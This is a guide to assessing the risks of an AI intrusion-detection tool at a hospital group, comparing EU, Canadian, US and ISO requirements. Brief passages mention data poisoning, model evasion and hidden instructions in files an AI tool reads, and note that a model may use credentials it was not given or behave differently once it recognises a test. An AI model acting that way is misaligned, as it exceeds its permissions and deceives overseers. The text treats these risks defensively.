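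This means the reviewer's objections go directly to the person who decides. An official who approves a tool despite a warning about intensive care workstations cannot later claim not to have known about the risk. The review also covers every high-impact use, whereas Canada exempts systems that score at level 1 from review.

The independence condition is weaker than it looks, because when an agency buys a finished product, hardly anybody there has taken part in "development". Read literally, the condition would allow the manager who recommended the hospital tool, or the analyst who will operate it, to review it. A careful agency would also exclude anyone who helped to choose, buy or configure the product. Even then, the reviewer and the project owner may share a boss, and the memorandum does not require a reviewer from outside the agency.

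An internal reviewer has some advantages for a security tool. They may already have clearance and know the network, and the agency does not have to send an outsider a description of its weak points. The agency could also have an internal security specialist and an outside expert review the tool together, with the outsider reading the most sensitive material on the premises.

### Consulting the people affected

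Expert reviewers may still not know what a lockout is like on a night shift. The staff whose accounts the tool can cut off know this, and their patients know it less directly.

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute designed an assessment for a proposed platform through which the NHS in England would give AI developers access to medical images. A team that wants the images writes down the benefits and harms it expects from its system. It then presents the project at a workshop, where patients and members of the public can raise harms that the team has missed. The team revises its assessment, and a committee considers the revised version when deciding whether to release the images. Because the committee can refuse, developers have a practical reason to listen to the workshop participants.

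The hospital group can keep that order by holding its workshops before it agrees to buy the tool. Nurses, doctors and porters could walk through a simulated lockout while the assessment team watches where they get stuck. The Executive Office of the President suggests that US agencies use methods such as this kind of direct observation, comment forms and public hearings.

The legal requirements to consult people are fairly weak. M-25-21 asks agencies to offer users and the public a way to give feedback "where appropriate". EU data protection law tells organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they process, with a similar qualification, and adds that this must not endanger the security of the processing. That condition limits what an organisation can reveal about an intrusion detector.

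Most of what staff and patients can usefully discuss is the consequences of an alert, which are much less secret than the detection methods. The group can therefore choose which subjects to discuss with each audience.

| Audience | Subjects |
|---|---|
| All staff and a panel of patients | How long different kinds of care can continue without a computer, how a locked-out user regains access, and whether managers may see behavioural records |
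| Staff representatives bound by confidentiality | What the tool records about each employee, who can read it, and how many people it would have wrongly cut off in trials |
| Assessment team and independent reviewer | Detection thresholds, devices that the tool never isolates, and attacks that it tends to miss |

The Government of Canada similarly advises departments that use national security systems in administrative decisions to meet every requirement of the directive except those likely to harm national security. A department may have to withhold some details, but it should still test for bias and monitor outcomes. Likewise, the hospital group can keep its thresholds secret and still ask nurses how quickly they need their accounts back.

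### How self-assessment goes wrong

Suppose the hospital's head of security chose the tool, fought for its budget and now has to rate its risks. That person could rate them too low without being dishonest, because someone who has spent a year arguing that intruders are the main danger will naturally pay more attention to missed attacks than to wrongful lockouts.

Canada's scoring rules leave room for the same bias. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, a department that has not investigated a danger can score lower than one that has investigated and found it.

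A department's claims about its own safeguards can even exempt a project from peer review. The form offers up to 169 risk points and 75 mitigation points, and a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. A project with 48 risk points scores about 28%, which is level 2 and requires peer review. The deduction lowers its score to about 24%, which is level 1 and requires none. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the mitigation points, so a department can qualify for the deduction without earning any of those 10.

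Above level 1, the peer reviewer should catch such errors, but the department selects the reviewer. The Canadian guide treats previous work on the system, personal or institutional ties, and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest. Reviewers must disclose them, and the department must not proceed if it cannot resolve them. The guide also advises departments to look outside their own staff, be wary of reviewing each other's projects, and pay the reviewer's institution where possible. These precautions are sensible, but the department still judges whether a conflict is serious. A consultant with no formal tie to the project may still soften a report in the hope of more work from the department.

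An outside authority could provide a stronger check. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* propose an expert audit, an expert board and a supervisory authority. Under the AI Act, deployers report their fundamental rights impact assessments to a market surveillance authority, which may find them hard to check. Ljungholm (2026) argues that enforcement authorities lack the technical training and resources to verify how complex algorithms work, and wants them equipped to carry out technical audits.

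The hospital group can take several steps without waiting for a regulator. It should treat an unanswered question about harm as a high risk until someone answers it. Its audit committee, which does not report to the head of security, should choose the reviewer and agree the fee before work starts. The reviewer needs the tool's original trial records, because a summary from the security team would bring back the conflict of interest. The reviewer should send the finished report to the security team and the executive who decides on deployment at the same time, so that nobody can tone it down before the executive reads it.

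If the group is in the EU, its data protection officer can provide another check. The law forbids the group to tell the officer how to do the job or to assign the officer duties that create a conflict of interest. The officer should therefore advise on the data protection assessment, and the team should write it.

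## Obtaining and using the developer's risk assessment

The vendor has most of the evidence the hospital group's team now needs about the tool: test results, known weaknesses and reports of what went wrong at other hospitals. On the facts so far, the tool is not a high-risk AI system, so the AI Act does not require the vendor to prepare the documents that such systems need. The group can still use the Act as a checklist of what to request, and write those items into the contract.

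### What each side can examine

The vendor can run the tool against thousands of recorded attacks, compare successive versions, and change the design if the results are poor. The group cannot inspect the detection model, but it knows facts about its wards and staff that the vendor cannot know, such as that six nurses on one ward share a workstation, or that the analyst on call at night lives 40 minutes away.

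Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, makes much the same division. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the developer has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. It must consider how much training to expect of the deployer and the "presumable context" of use. A vendor that presumes every customer has analysts on duty all night could therefore comply with Article 9 but produce an assessment that doesn't fit this hospital.

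US disaster officials ran into a similar gap with a model that estimates structural damage from aerial images. They found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions its training images did not cover. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office of 13 purchases at four federal agencies, reports that the officials did not document these problems. Colleagues who use the same contract elsewhere may have to rediscover them.

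### From risk management to instructions for use

Under Article 9, the developer identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates how serious they are, both in normal use and in misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and later adds any risks that come to light through post-market monitoring. It then chooses measures in a fixed order of preference. The vendor of the hospital tool might proceed like this:

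1. **Design.** Make it impossible for the tool to isolate an infusion pump.
2. **Controls.** Where the risk remains, have each isolation lapse after ten minutes unless an analyst confirms it.
3. **Information and training.** Warn customers that shared accounts can look like stolen ones.

The developer has to judge the residual risk acceptable, but that judgement does not bind the deployer. A vendor may reasonably accept one wrongful isolation a month at a typical customer, while a hospital with a large intensive care unit may not.

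The European Commission's text also requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. The group should ask its vendor for those thresholds and when it set them. A vendor that fixed a maximum false-positive rate before testing offers better evidence than one that ran 20 tests and advertised the best result.

Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation, a detailed file on the system's design, data, tests and risk management. The file is for the authorities and the notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain products before sale. Deployers have no general right under the Act to read it, even when they buy a high-risk system. The amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply a simplified version.

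What deployers do receive is the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out their minimum contents, which include:

- the system's intended purpose, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested and that the deployer can expect, with anything known to affect them
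- when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people, and information about the data behind it
- the measures for human oversight
- any changes to the system that the developer had already planned at the first conformity assessment
- the maintenance it needs, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

The words "when appropriate" give developers some discretion over an item that matters to the hospital. An employee with a disability may use software that types and clicks for them, and a security tool could misclassify the rapid, regular input as an automated attack. The vendor may not have tested for this, so the group has to ask whether it did.

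The European Union's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum score. The developer must declare in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Officials at the US standards institute NIST told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI services vary so much. Two vendors can therefore both advertise 99% accuracy even though they measured different things.

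Robustness includes coping with faults and, in systems that continue to learn, with feedback loops. For example, if the tool often cuts off staff who log in at night, they may start asking day staff to enter their notes instead. Night logins then become rarer, so the tool rates the remaining ones as even more suspicious.

The European Union's cybersecurity requirement covers attacks on the AI itself. In data poisoning, for instance, an intruder could copy a few more patient records each night until the tool learns to treat bulk copying as normal. In model evasion, the attacker crafts activity that the finished model fails to recognise, without touching the training data.

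The deployer then uses this material in its own assessment. If it relies on the developer's impact assessment, as *Article 27* permits in similar cases, it must update anything that has changed. The hospital group can apply the same rule to its voluntary assessment, and should judge similarity item by item. An assessment from another hospital with the same devices may be good evidence about detection, but if that hospital has analysts on site all night, its estimate of how long a lockout lasts will be far too short for this group.

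### When a customer gives the tool a high-risk purpose

A deployer that uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, as the hospital group would if it began scoring staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The new provider needs a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a product that another company built.

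The original Act already required the first developer to help. The 2026 amendments specify what that help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The amendments also add breaches of this duty to the list of offences that can bring a fine.

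A vendor that clearly forbids such a change is exempt from this duty. One sentence in the licence is enough, and most security vendors have good reason to include it. Even where the duty applies, trade secrets stay protected. A customer that plans to change the tool's purpose should therefore negotiate the handover before signing.

The duty does not help a customer that uses an ordinary security tool as the vendor intended. The hospital group could have a legal claim under Article 25 to the list of failure modes if it started using the tool to evaluate nurses, but not while it uses the tool only to catch intruders. The group can still copy the article's three items into its contract.

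Article 25 also requires the developer of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, component or service for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

### What the cybersecurity presumption proves

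The amendments also added Article 42(3), under which a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products. Broadly, the product and the developer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The developer's declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

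According to a recital in the text from the Future of Life Institute, the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The presumption covers only what the declaration covers. If a declaration covers encryption and software updates but not data poisoning, it does not establish whether the system resists data poisoning.

The presumption also does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. A tool could be very hard to hack and still regularly isolate the wrong workstation.

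The presumption also does not show that a deployer has installed the product safely. The hospital tool can disconnect machines across the whole network, so an intruder who took over its control panel could shut down wards. Even if the vendor designed that panel well, the group may give five people the same password or leave open the remote connection that the vendor used during installation. No product declaration covers those choices, so the group's own security staff have to check them.

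Some vendors cannot use the presumption. A manufacturer that built the detection software into an infusion pump could not, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. For the stand-alone hospital tool, the presumption has no legal effect because the tool is not high-risk. The Act may still apply to that tool, and its main requirements begin on 11 December 2027. The Act puts intrusion detection and prevention products in a class that needs an outside check. A group that buys such a product after that date should ask for the declaration and confirm that it covers the version on offer.

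### Tools built on general-purpose models

If the vendor uses a large language model to read each alert and recommend whether to isolate a device, a third organisation, the model's developer, also has relevant evidence. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The vendor is an integrator, and also a fine-tuner if it has trained the model further on security data. The hospital group has a contract only with the vendor, so it must get most information about the model through the vendor.

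The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. It places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter write two main documents.

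The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses its models and what level of risk would make it add safeguards or hold back a release. It must also allocate responsibility inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories have to assign risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A buyer can ask whether the people who provided assurance were independent of the team that wanted to release the model.

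The Model Report applies the framework to one model. It gives the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories send it to the AI Office, and customers may see only a summary. Customers can usually read the system card, a document that many developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Each developer decides what goes into its system card, so the cards are hard to compare.

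The Code requires signatories to examine whether a model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Testers may have the model break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text, attack a simulated company network in several steps, or search real software for unknown flaws. A high score shows what the model can do in an attack, but it is poor evidence that a product built on the model will protect a hospital, because spotting 20 malicious events among 2 million is a different task. The results are still useful to the group because they indicate what intruders may be able to do, and what the group's own tool might do if an attacker hid instructions in a file that it reads.

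Developers can respond to such capabilities by restricting who may use them. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The split suits cybersecurity because someone who finds a software flaw may want to repair it or exploit it.

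Because of this split, the hospital group needs to know more than the model's name. If the vendor builds on Fable, a safeguard might stop the tool from analysing malicious code during an attack, while a vendor that builds on Mythos may have to supply more of the controls itself. The group should find out which product the vendor tested and whether that product will run on the group's network.

The group can also use safety tests on the model to decide what to ask about permissions. For example, a developer may test whether its model uses passwords or files that nobody gave it for the task. A good result does not reliably predict how the model will behave in a hospital, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The group should still ask which passwords the tool's model could access.

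Governments may also test a model. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

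This testing gives the hospital group very little to put in its assessment. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Even a published result would describe the model, but the group is buying a product with its own settings, permissions and detection rules.

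### The hospital's handover table

In this invented example, all of the vendor's claims are true, and the group can compare each one with the conditions in which the vendor tested it.

| Vendor's claim | How the vendor tested it | What differs at the hospital | Question left for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool detects 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones | Recorded traffic from office networks | Scanners, infusion pumps and other medical devices produce much of the traffic | Do both rates hold on this network? |
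| 99% of alerts are correct | A test set in which one event in ten was malicious | One event in 100,000 is malicious | What share of alerts will be correct here? |
| The tool learns a user's normal behaviour in two weeks | Office staff with fixed hours and their own computers | Rotating shifts, agency nurses and shared workstations | How many legitimate users will look suspicious? |
| It isolates a device within five seconds | Laptops and servers | Workstations that nurses use to check prescriptions | What care stops, and how long can the ward manage? |
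| An analyst can reverse an isolation in two minutes | A security centre with staff on duty day and night | One analyst on call, 40 minutes away | How long would a lockout at 3 a.m. last? |
| The tool resists attempts to corrupt what it learns | Staged attacks on a clean laboratory network | An intruder may already be inside when learning begins | Who checks the network first? |
| The vendor tests every update before release | The vendor's own reference network | Old devices that the vendor does not have | Can the group try an update on a few machines first? |

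The second claim would mislead a buyer most easily. Out of every 10,000 events in the vendor's test set, 1,000 were malicious. The tool flagged 990 of those and 9 of the 9,000 harmless events, so about 99% of its alerts were correct. At the hospital, almost all of the 2 million daily events are harmless, so false alarms will make up a much larger share of the alerts. The vendor's figure is accurate for its test set, but the group can't use it to decide how many analysts it needs.

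A trial in shadow mode can answer the first three questions. To answer the two about isolation, the group needs to talk to ward managers and look at the on-call rota, which it could do this week. The answer to the last depends on the contract.

### Contract terms that secure the information

Memorandum M-25-22, the White House budget office's companion to M-25-21, covers how federal agencies should buy AI. According to the law firm Hunton, agencies must make sure their contracts let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks. The memorandum also encourages them to have vendors regularly reassess their systems and correct new problems. According to GAO, it advises agencies that run independent tests to use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data in real use.

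An agency that omits such terms may be unable to add them later. US disaster officials bought a tool for drafting local hazard plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. They told GAO that using the existing contract limited the AI terms they could include, and that they could not make the vendor run tests after the award.

The hospital group's contract should cover at least the following:

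- **Test access.** The group may run the tool in shadow mode before accepting it, use test data that the vendor has not seen, and involve an outside reviewer. It may share the results with regulators and other hospitals.
- **Known failures.** The vendor lists the tool's known limitations and failure modes, keeps the list current, and warns the group about relevant failures at other customers.
- **Notice of updates.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the underlying model or lets the tool act on a new kind of device. Urgent detection rules can arrive at once, with a record of what changed, and the group can reverse them.
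- **Logs.** The tool records the evidence for each alert, the action it took and the software version that was running. The group can export these records without the vendor's help and keep them after the contract ends.
- **Data.** The vendor may not train its models on the group's data without explicit consent. M-25-22 suggests similar protection for government data.
- **New AI features.** Any addition stays off until the group has assessed it. GAO describes a government buyer of maintenance software that received a chatbot the vendor had offered as an extra, without any defined requirement for one.

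A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for AI purchases, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The lighter version is a sensible starting point here, but the hospital's lawyer will need to add terms about isolating devices.

These rights help little if nobody has time to use them. One purchase in GAO's sample, a machine learning tool that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses to find anomalies on networks, closely resembles the hospital tool. CISA officials rely on specialists to oversee the vendor after the contract award, and told GAO that trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their work. The hospital group should therefore name the person who will read the update notices and logs, and budget for that person's time.

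### When the vendor refuses

The best time to ask for the developer's risk assessment is before choosing a vendor. M-25-22 directs agencies to determine early whether a purchase is likely to support a high-impact use, and to state the documentation requirements in the invitation to bid. A hospital group can do the same while several companies are still competing for its business. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to analyse images, told GAO that they gave several vendors relatively small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. A small hospital with less bargaining power could buy jointly with others.

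If a vendor still refuses, the group should find out why. Some refusals are reasonable, because a detailed list of the attacks that the tool misses would help an intruder. In that case, the vendor could show the list to the independent reviewer at the vendor's premises, or answer specific questions in writing under a confidentiality agreement. Sometimes the vendor has no results because it never ran the test. The group should get that in writing, since "we have not tested this on medical devices" is useful evidence.

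The group can fill some gaps itself with a shadow-mode trial, which will reveal false alarms whether or not the vendor shares its figures. But the group cannot easily find out how the vendor trained the model or how well the model withstands poisoning, so it should rate those risks as high and limit the tool's powers to match. For instance, the group could buy the tool only to raise alerts, or let it isolate office laptops but nothing on a ward.

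If the vendor refuses either to provide logs or to give notice of updates, that should rule out automatic isolation altogether. The group needs logs to work out why a ward lost its workstation, and without notice of updates it cannot know whether the tool it tested is still the one running on its network. The assessment should quote any such refusal for the executive who decides on deployment.

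## Describing the system and rating its harms

Once the hospital group's team has the vendor's answers and has recorded any refusals, it can start writing. It first describes the tool and where it will run, then judges how the tool could hurt people. The description comes first because nobody can rate the harm from a permission that the team never wrote down.

### What four frameworks require

The EU has the shortest list of contents. Under *Article 27* of the AI Act, a deployer describes:

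- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the people and groups whom that use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of what the developer has disclosed
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if a risk becomes real, including internal governance and a way to complain

The US memorandum M-25-21 has seven required elements, and Canada's questionnaire has 106 scored questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC added another list in May 2025 with *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005), which is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

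| | EU, Article 27 | Canada | US, M-25-21 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The deployer's process | Reasons for automating, and the decision concerned | Purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process | Purpose, intended uses and unintended uses |
| Setting | Period and frequency of use | The line of business | No separate item | Places, languages and constraints |
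| People | Groups likely to feel the effects | Clients, including disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities | The public | People directly affected, and other interested parties |
| Data and model | No separate item | Separate scored areas for data and algorithm | Quality of the data, and capability of the model | Separate parts on data, algorithms and models |
| Harms | Specific risks to those groups | Effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, with their duration and reversibility | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Harms and benefits, system failures and foreseeable misuse |
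| Response | Oversight, governance and complaints | Consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy | Planned mitigation, and a schedule for reassessment | Measures to address harms and benefits |

The memorandum from the Executive Office of the President also requires a cost analysis, and agencies must document the effects of both using and not using AI. Canada's form includes a similar question about what would happen without the system. Article 27 has no such requirement. This is a gap for a security tool, because a hospital team that worked only from the EU list could record every possible lockout without recording any of the attacks the tool would stop.

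The heading for unintended uses in 42005 is valuable because a team that describes only the intended purpose will leave out the harms from other uses. The hospital tool, for example, becomes much more dangerous to staff if managers start using its scores in appraisals.

Because its assessment is voluntary, the group can combine the lists. Article 27's six headings are a sensible structure for an EU hospital. The team should add the tool's permissions, the current security arrangements, the consequences of not using the tool, and its foreseeable misuse.

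### The draft EU questionnaire

The European Commission's draft questionnaire of November 2026, open for comment until 15 January 2027, follows the structure of Article 27(1). The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The accompanying draft notice explains which deployers must do the assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the developer's obligations.

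The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, the deployers that Article 27 covers will have to use it. The Commission plans an online version that they can fill in on its information platform for the Act.

In April 2025, the European network of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on how to do the assessment. The comment period and the draft notice partly meet both requests. The trial is for deployers, so patients and employees will have to give their views in the comment period.

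The hospital group can file its answers under Article 27's headings now and move them into the final template if it needs to. It should not build its forms around the draft's exact wording, which may change after the consultation.

### Describing the hospital tool

Kumar, in *The FRIA is coming*, draws on conversations with privacy, security and compliance teams in 2026. The teams could usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but they were much less certain what the system could reach once somebody had connected it to email, personnel files or legal documents. This is one practitioner's impression, but the gap would be serious for the hospital tool, because almost all the harm it could do comes from its connections.

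The group's description might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect intruders on the network and contain them before they reach patient records or shut down systems |
| Present arrangement | Analysts read alerts from older software by day, and one analyst is on call at night, 40 minutes away |
| Period and frequency | Continuous, under a three-year contract |
| What it reads | About 2 million events a day, including logins, file transfers and the number of patient records each user opens |
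| What it can do | Isolate any device or cut off any account within five seconds, without approval |
| What it connects to | The staff directory, the network switches and the vendor's update service |
| People it can affect | Patients, employees and agency nurses |
| Setting | Wards, pharmacy, laboratories and offices, with shared workstations and some very old devices |
| Human control | An analyst at a console can reverse an isolation in two minutes |
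| Complaints | A locked-out user phones the help desk, which closes at 8 p.m. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Managers ask for staff risk scores, or analysts look up colleagues out of curiosity |
| Without the tool | An intruder who gets in at night may have several hours before anyone notices |
| Not yet known | How well the tool handles medical devices, and whether it can read the staff rota |

A network engineer should fill in the entries on access from the actual configuration, because a product brochure will describe what the tool needs but may omit what the installer granted. For example, if the tool can read the staff rota, it can detect that a nurse who logs in at 2 a.m. is on duty and may leave her account alone, but it would also hold more information about every employee's movements. The team has to know whether the tool has this access before it can judge either effect.

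The row on people also needs some care. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form from Catalonia that combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, includes a question on whether the AI could affect the rights of the individuals concerned "or third parties". The hospital's tool monitors staff accounts and devices, so a team might think first of staff, but the worst injuries could happen to patients, who don't use those accounts or devices.

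### From the description to the harms

The team can identify the harms by considering four situations for each of the tool's powers: the tool acts correctly, acts wrongly, fails to act, or acts because an attacker has tricked it. In each situation, the team traces the consequences past intermediate effects, such as a workstation going offline, to the people affected.

The team should rate the same malfunction separately for different locations. Suppose a hospital workstation starts copying large files because a technician has scheduled a backup. The tool classifies the copying as data theft and isolates the workstation. During the day, an analyst reconnects it in two minutes. At 3 a.m., the on-call analyst first has to travel for 40 minutes, so staff go without the workstation for at least 42. In the billing office, nobody would notice until morning. In intensive care, a doctor might change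 a dose during the outage, and the nurse giving the drug would not be able to see the change.

The tool can also flag the wrong person. A nurse covering for a colleague on another ward opens 70 unfamiliar records in one shift, as someone using a stolen password might. The tool blocks her account and creates an alert naming her. An analyst can restore the account, but the suspicion may last much longer if her manager hears about the alert and never learns that it was false.

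Some groups may suffer such mistakes far more often than others. Suppose that in one month the tool wrongly cuts off 9 of 900 permanent day staff and 10 of 100 agency nurses. The overall rate of 1.9% might look tolerable, but the rate is 1% for the day staff and 10% for the agency nurses. An agency nurse who keeps losing access may also lose shifts, since wards will prefer someone whose account works. If a larger share of the agency nurses than of the permanent staff are migrants, the hospital could be treating migrants worse even though the tool has no data on nationality. To find such differences, the team needs figures by contract and shift. It also has to ask staff about assistive software, because the group may have no record of who uses it.

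An intrusion the tool misses could do more damage than any of these. An intruder might copy every patient's records, or encrypt the hospital's systems and stop operations for days. But intruders can get past the present software too, so the team has to separate the harm the tool adds from the harm that would happen anyway. The tool adds harm if analysts stop looking for themselves because they trust the alerts, or if the group cuts the night on-call post to pay for the licence.

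Finally, an attacker could turn the tool against the hospital. After taking over one machine, the attacker sends traffic that resembles known malicious software and appears to come from workstations on several wards, so the tool isolates all of them. Alternatively, the attacker enters nurses' usernames with wrong passwords until the tool cuts off their accounts. The attacker can choose when to do this. The analyst must then either leave the automatic isolation on or switch it off, which gets the wards working again but lets the real intrusion spread.

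Before rating these harms, the team needs to agree on what its words mean. It could use definitions like these:

| Level | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Inconvenience, with no effect on care or employment | Less than once in five years |
| Medium | Delay or distress that staff can put right the same day | Up to once a year |
| High | Temporary injury, lost pay or exposure of sensitive records | Up to once a month |
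| Very high | Death, permanent injury or loss of care for many patients | More than once a month |

Severity and likelihood must refer to the same outcome. The tool may isolate a ward workstation every month, but a patient suffers serious injury only if the isolation coincides with an urgent change in treatment. A team would greatly overstate the risk if it combined the severity of the injury with the frequency of the isolations, and would understate it if it combined the frequency of the injury with the severity of a short delay.

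The team's first ratings are for the tool with its standard settings, before the group adds any safeguards:

| Harm | People at risk | Severity | Likelihood | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool cuts off a clinical device | Patients who depend on the device | Very high in intensive care, low in the billing office | Medium for a serious injury, very high for a short delay | Staff can restore the connection, but an injury may be permanent |
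| The tool wrongly suspects a member of staff | Nurses with irregular hours or shared workstations | Medium, or high if it affects their employment | Very high | An analyst can restore the account, but suspicion may remain |
| The tool flags some groups more often | Agency nurses, night staff and users of assistive software | High | High | The group can change the settings and repay lost wages, but trust is harder to restore |
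| The tool misses an intrusion | Patients and staff across the group | Very high | Medium | Staff can rebuild systems, but nobody can recall stolen records |
| An attacker provokes false isolations | Patients on several wards at once | Very high | Low | Staff can reconnect devices, but the attacker can repeat the attack |

The likelihood ratings are the weakest part of the table, because nobody has yet run the tool on this network. Beside each rating, the team should write the reason for it and the evidence that would change it, such as "very high, because the vendor tested only office staff with fixed hours; revise after the trial". A trial in shadow mode will show how often the tool would isolate clinical devices and flag staff as suspicious, overall and by group. It will show little about isolations that an attacker provokes unless it includes a staged attack.

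### Canada's points and levels

Canada converts the answers into a score. The Government of Canada divides the questions as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
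| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave it unchanged. The result is the current score.
3. Divide the current score by 169 and find the level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

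The level determines which safeguards the directive requires. Because 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. Take a project with a raw score of 95, which is 56.2% of the maximum and falls in Level III:

| Mitigation points | Share of the maximum | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 95 | 56.2% | III |
| 62 | 80.5% | 80.75 | 47.8% | II |

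A single point moves the project down a level. In an older version of the form, a department could earn one point by logging each time an official overrode the system. Logging overrides is good practice, but it hardly reduces a system's impact from high to moderate.

A department gets the full deduction whether it has 62 mitigation points or 77, and no deduction if it has 61 or fewer. The deduction lowers the level only for projects near the bottom of their range. For example, a project with 110 risk points (65.1%) drops to 93.5 (55.3%) but remains in Level III. Because the published ranges are in whole percentages, a score of 85 points (50.3%) falls into a gap between Levels II and III.

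A department that adds safeguards later can lower the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. This at least prevents officials from dropping a level informally and abandoning the safeguards that the higher level required.

For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials responsible for the tool. Features such as the use of personal data add points. Civil servants on the Treasury Board team set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, and they have adjusted the scoring as they added questions.

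Because of those judgements, low scores in other areas can greatly reduce the rating of a system that could do grave harm. The data area can contribute 55 points and the impact area only 52. A system with the maximum for impact and nothing anywhere else would score 30.8%, which is Level II. No real project would have such answers, because a system that could seriously injure people would almost certainly score points in other areas too.

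The form also fits the hospital tool badly. It was designed for administrative decisions about clients, and includes questions on whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long they last. Somebody thinking about the workstation would answer "reversible" and "brief" because its connection can soon be restored, but the loss of connection may cause a patient lasting or irreversible harm.

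### A published Canadian assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance model show how little a level can convey. Officers recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. They have had about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close the cases with no expected change and send the others to officers.

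The project received 30 risk points and Level I. The department rated it as having "little to no impact" on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests, and the environment. It also answered that the clients, people claiming unemployment benefits, were not particularly vulnerable. It gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including those about the reasons for its ratings on rights and equality.

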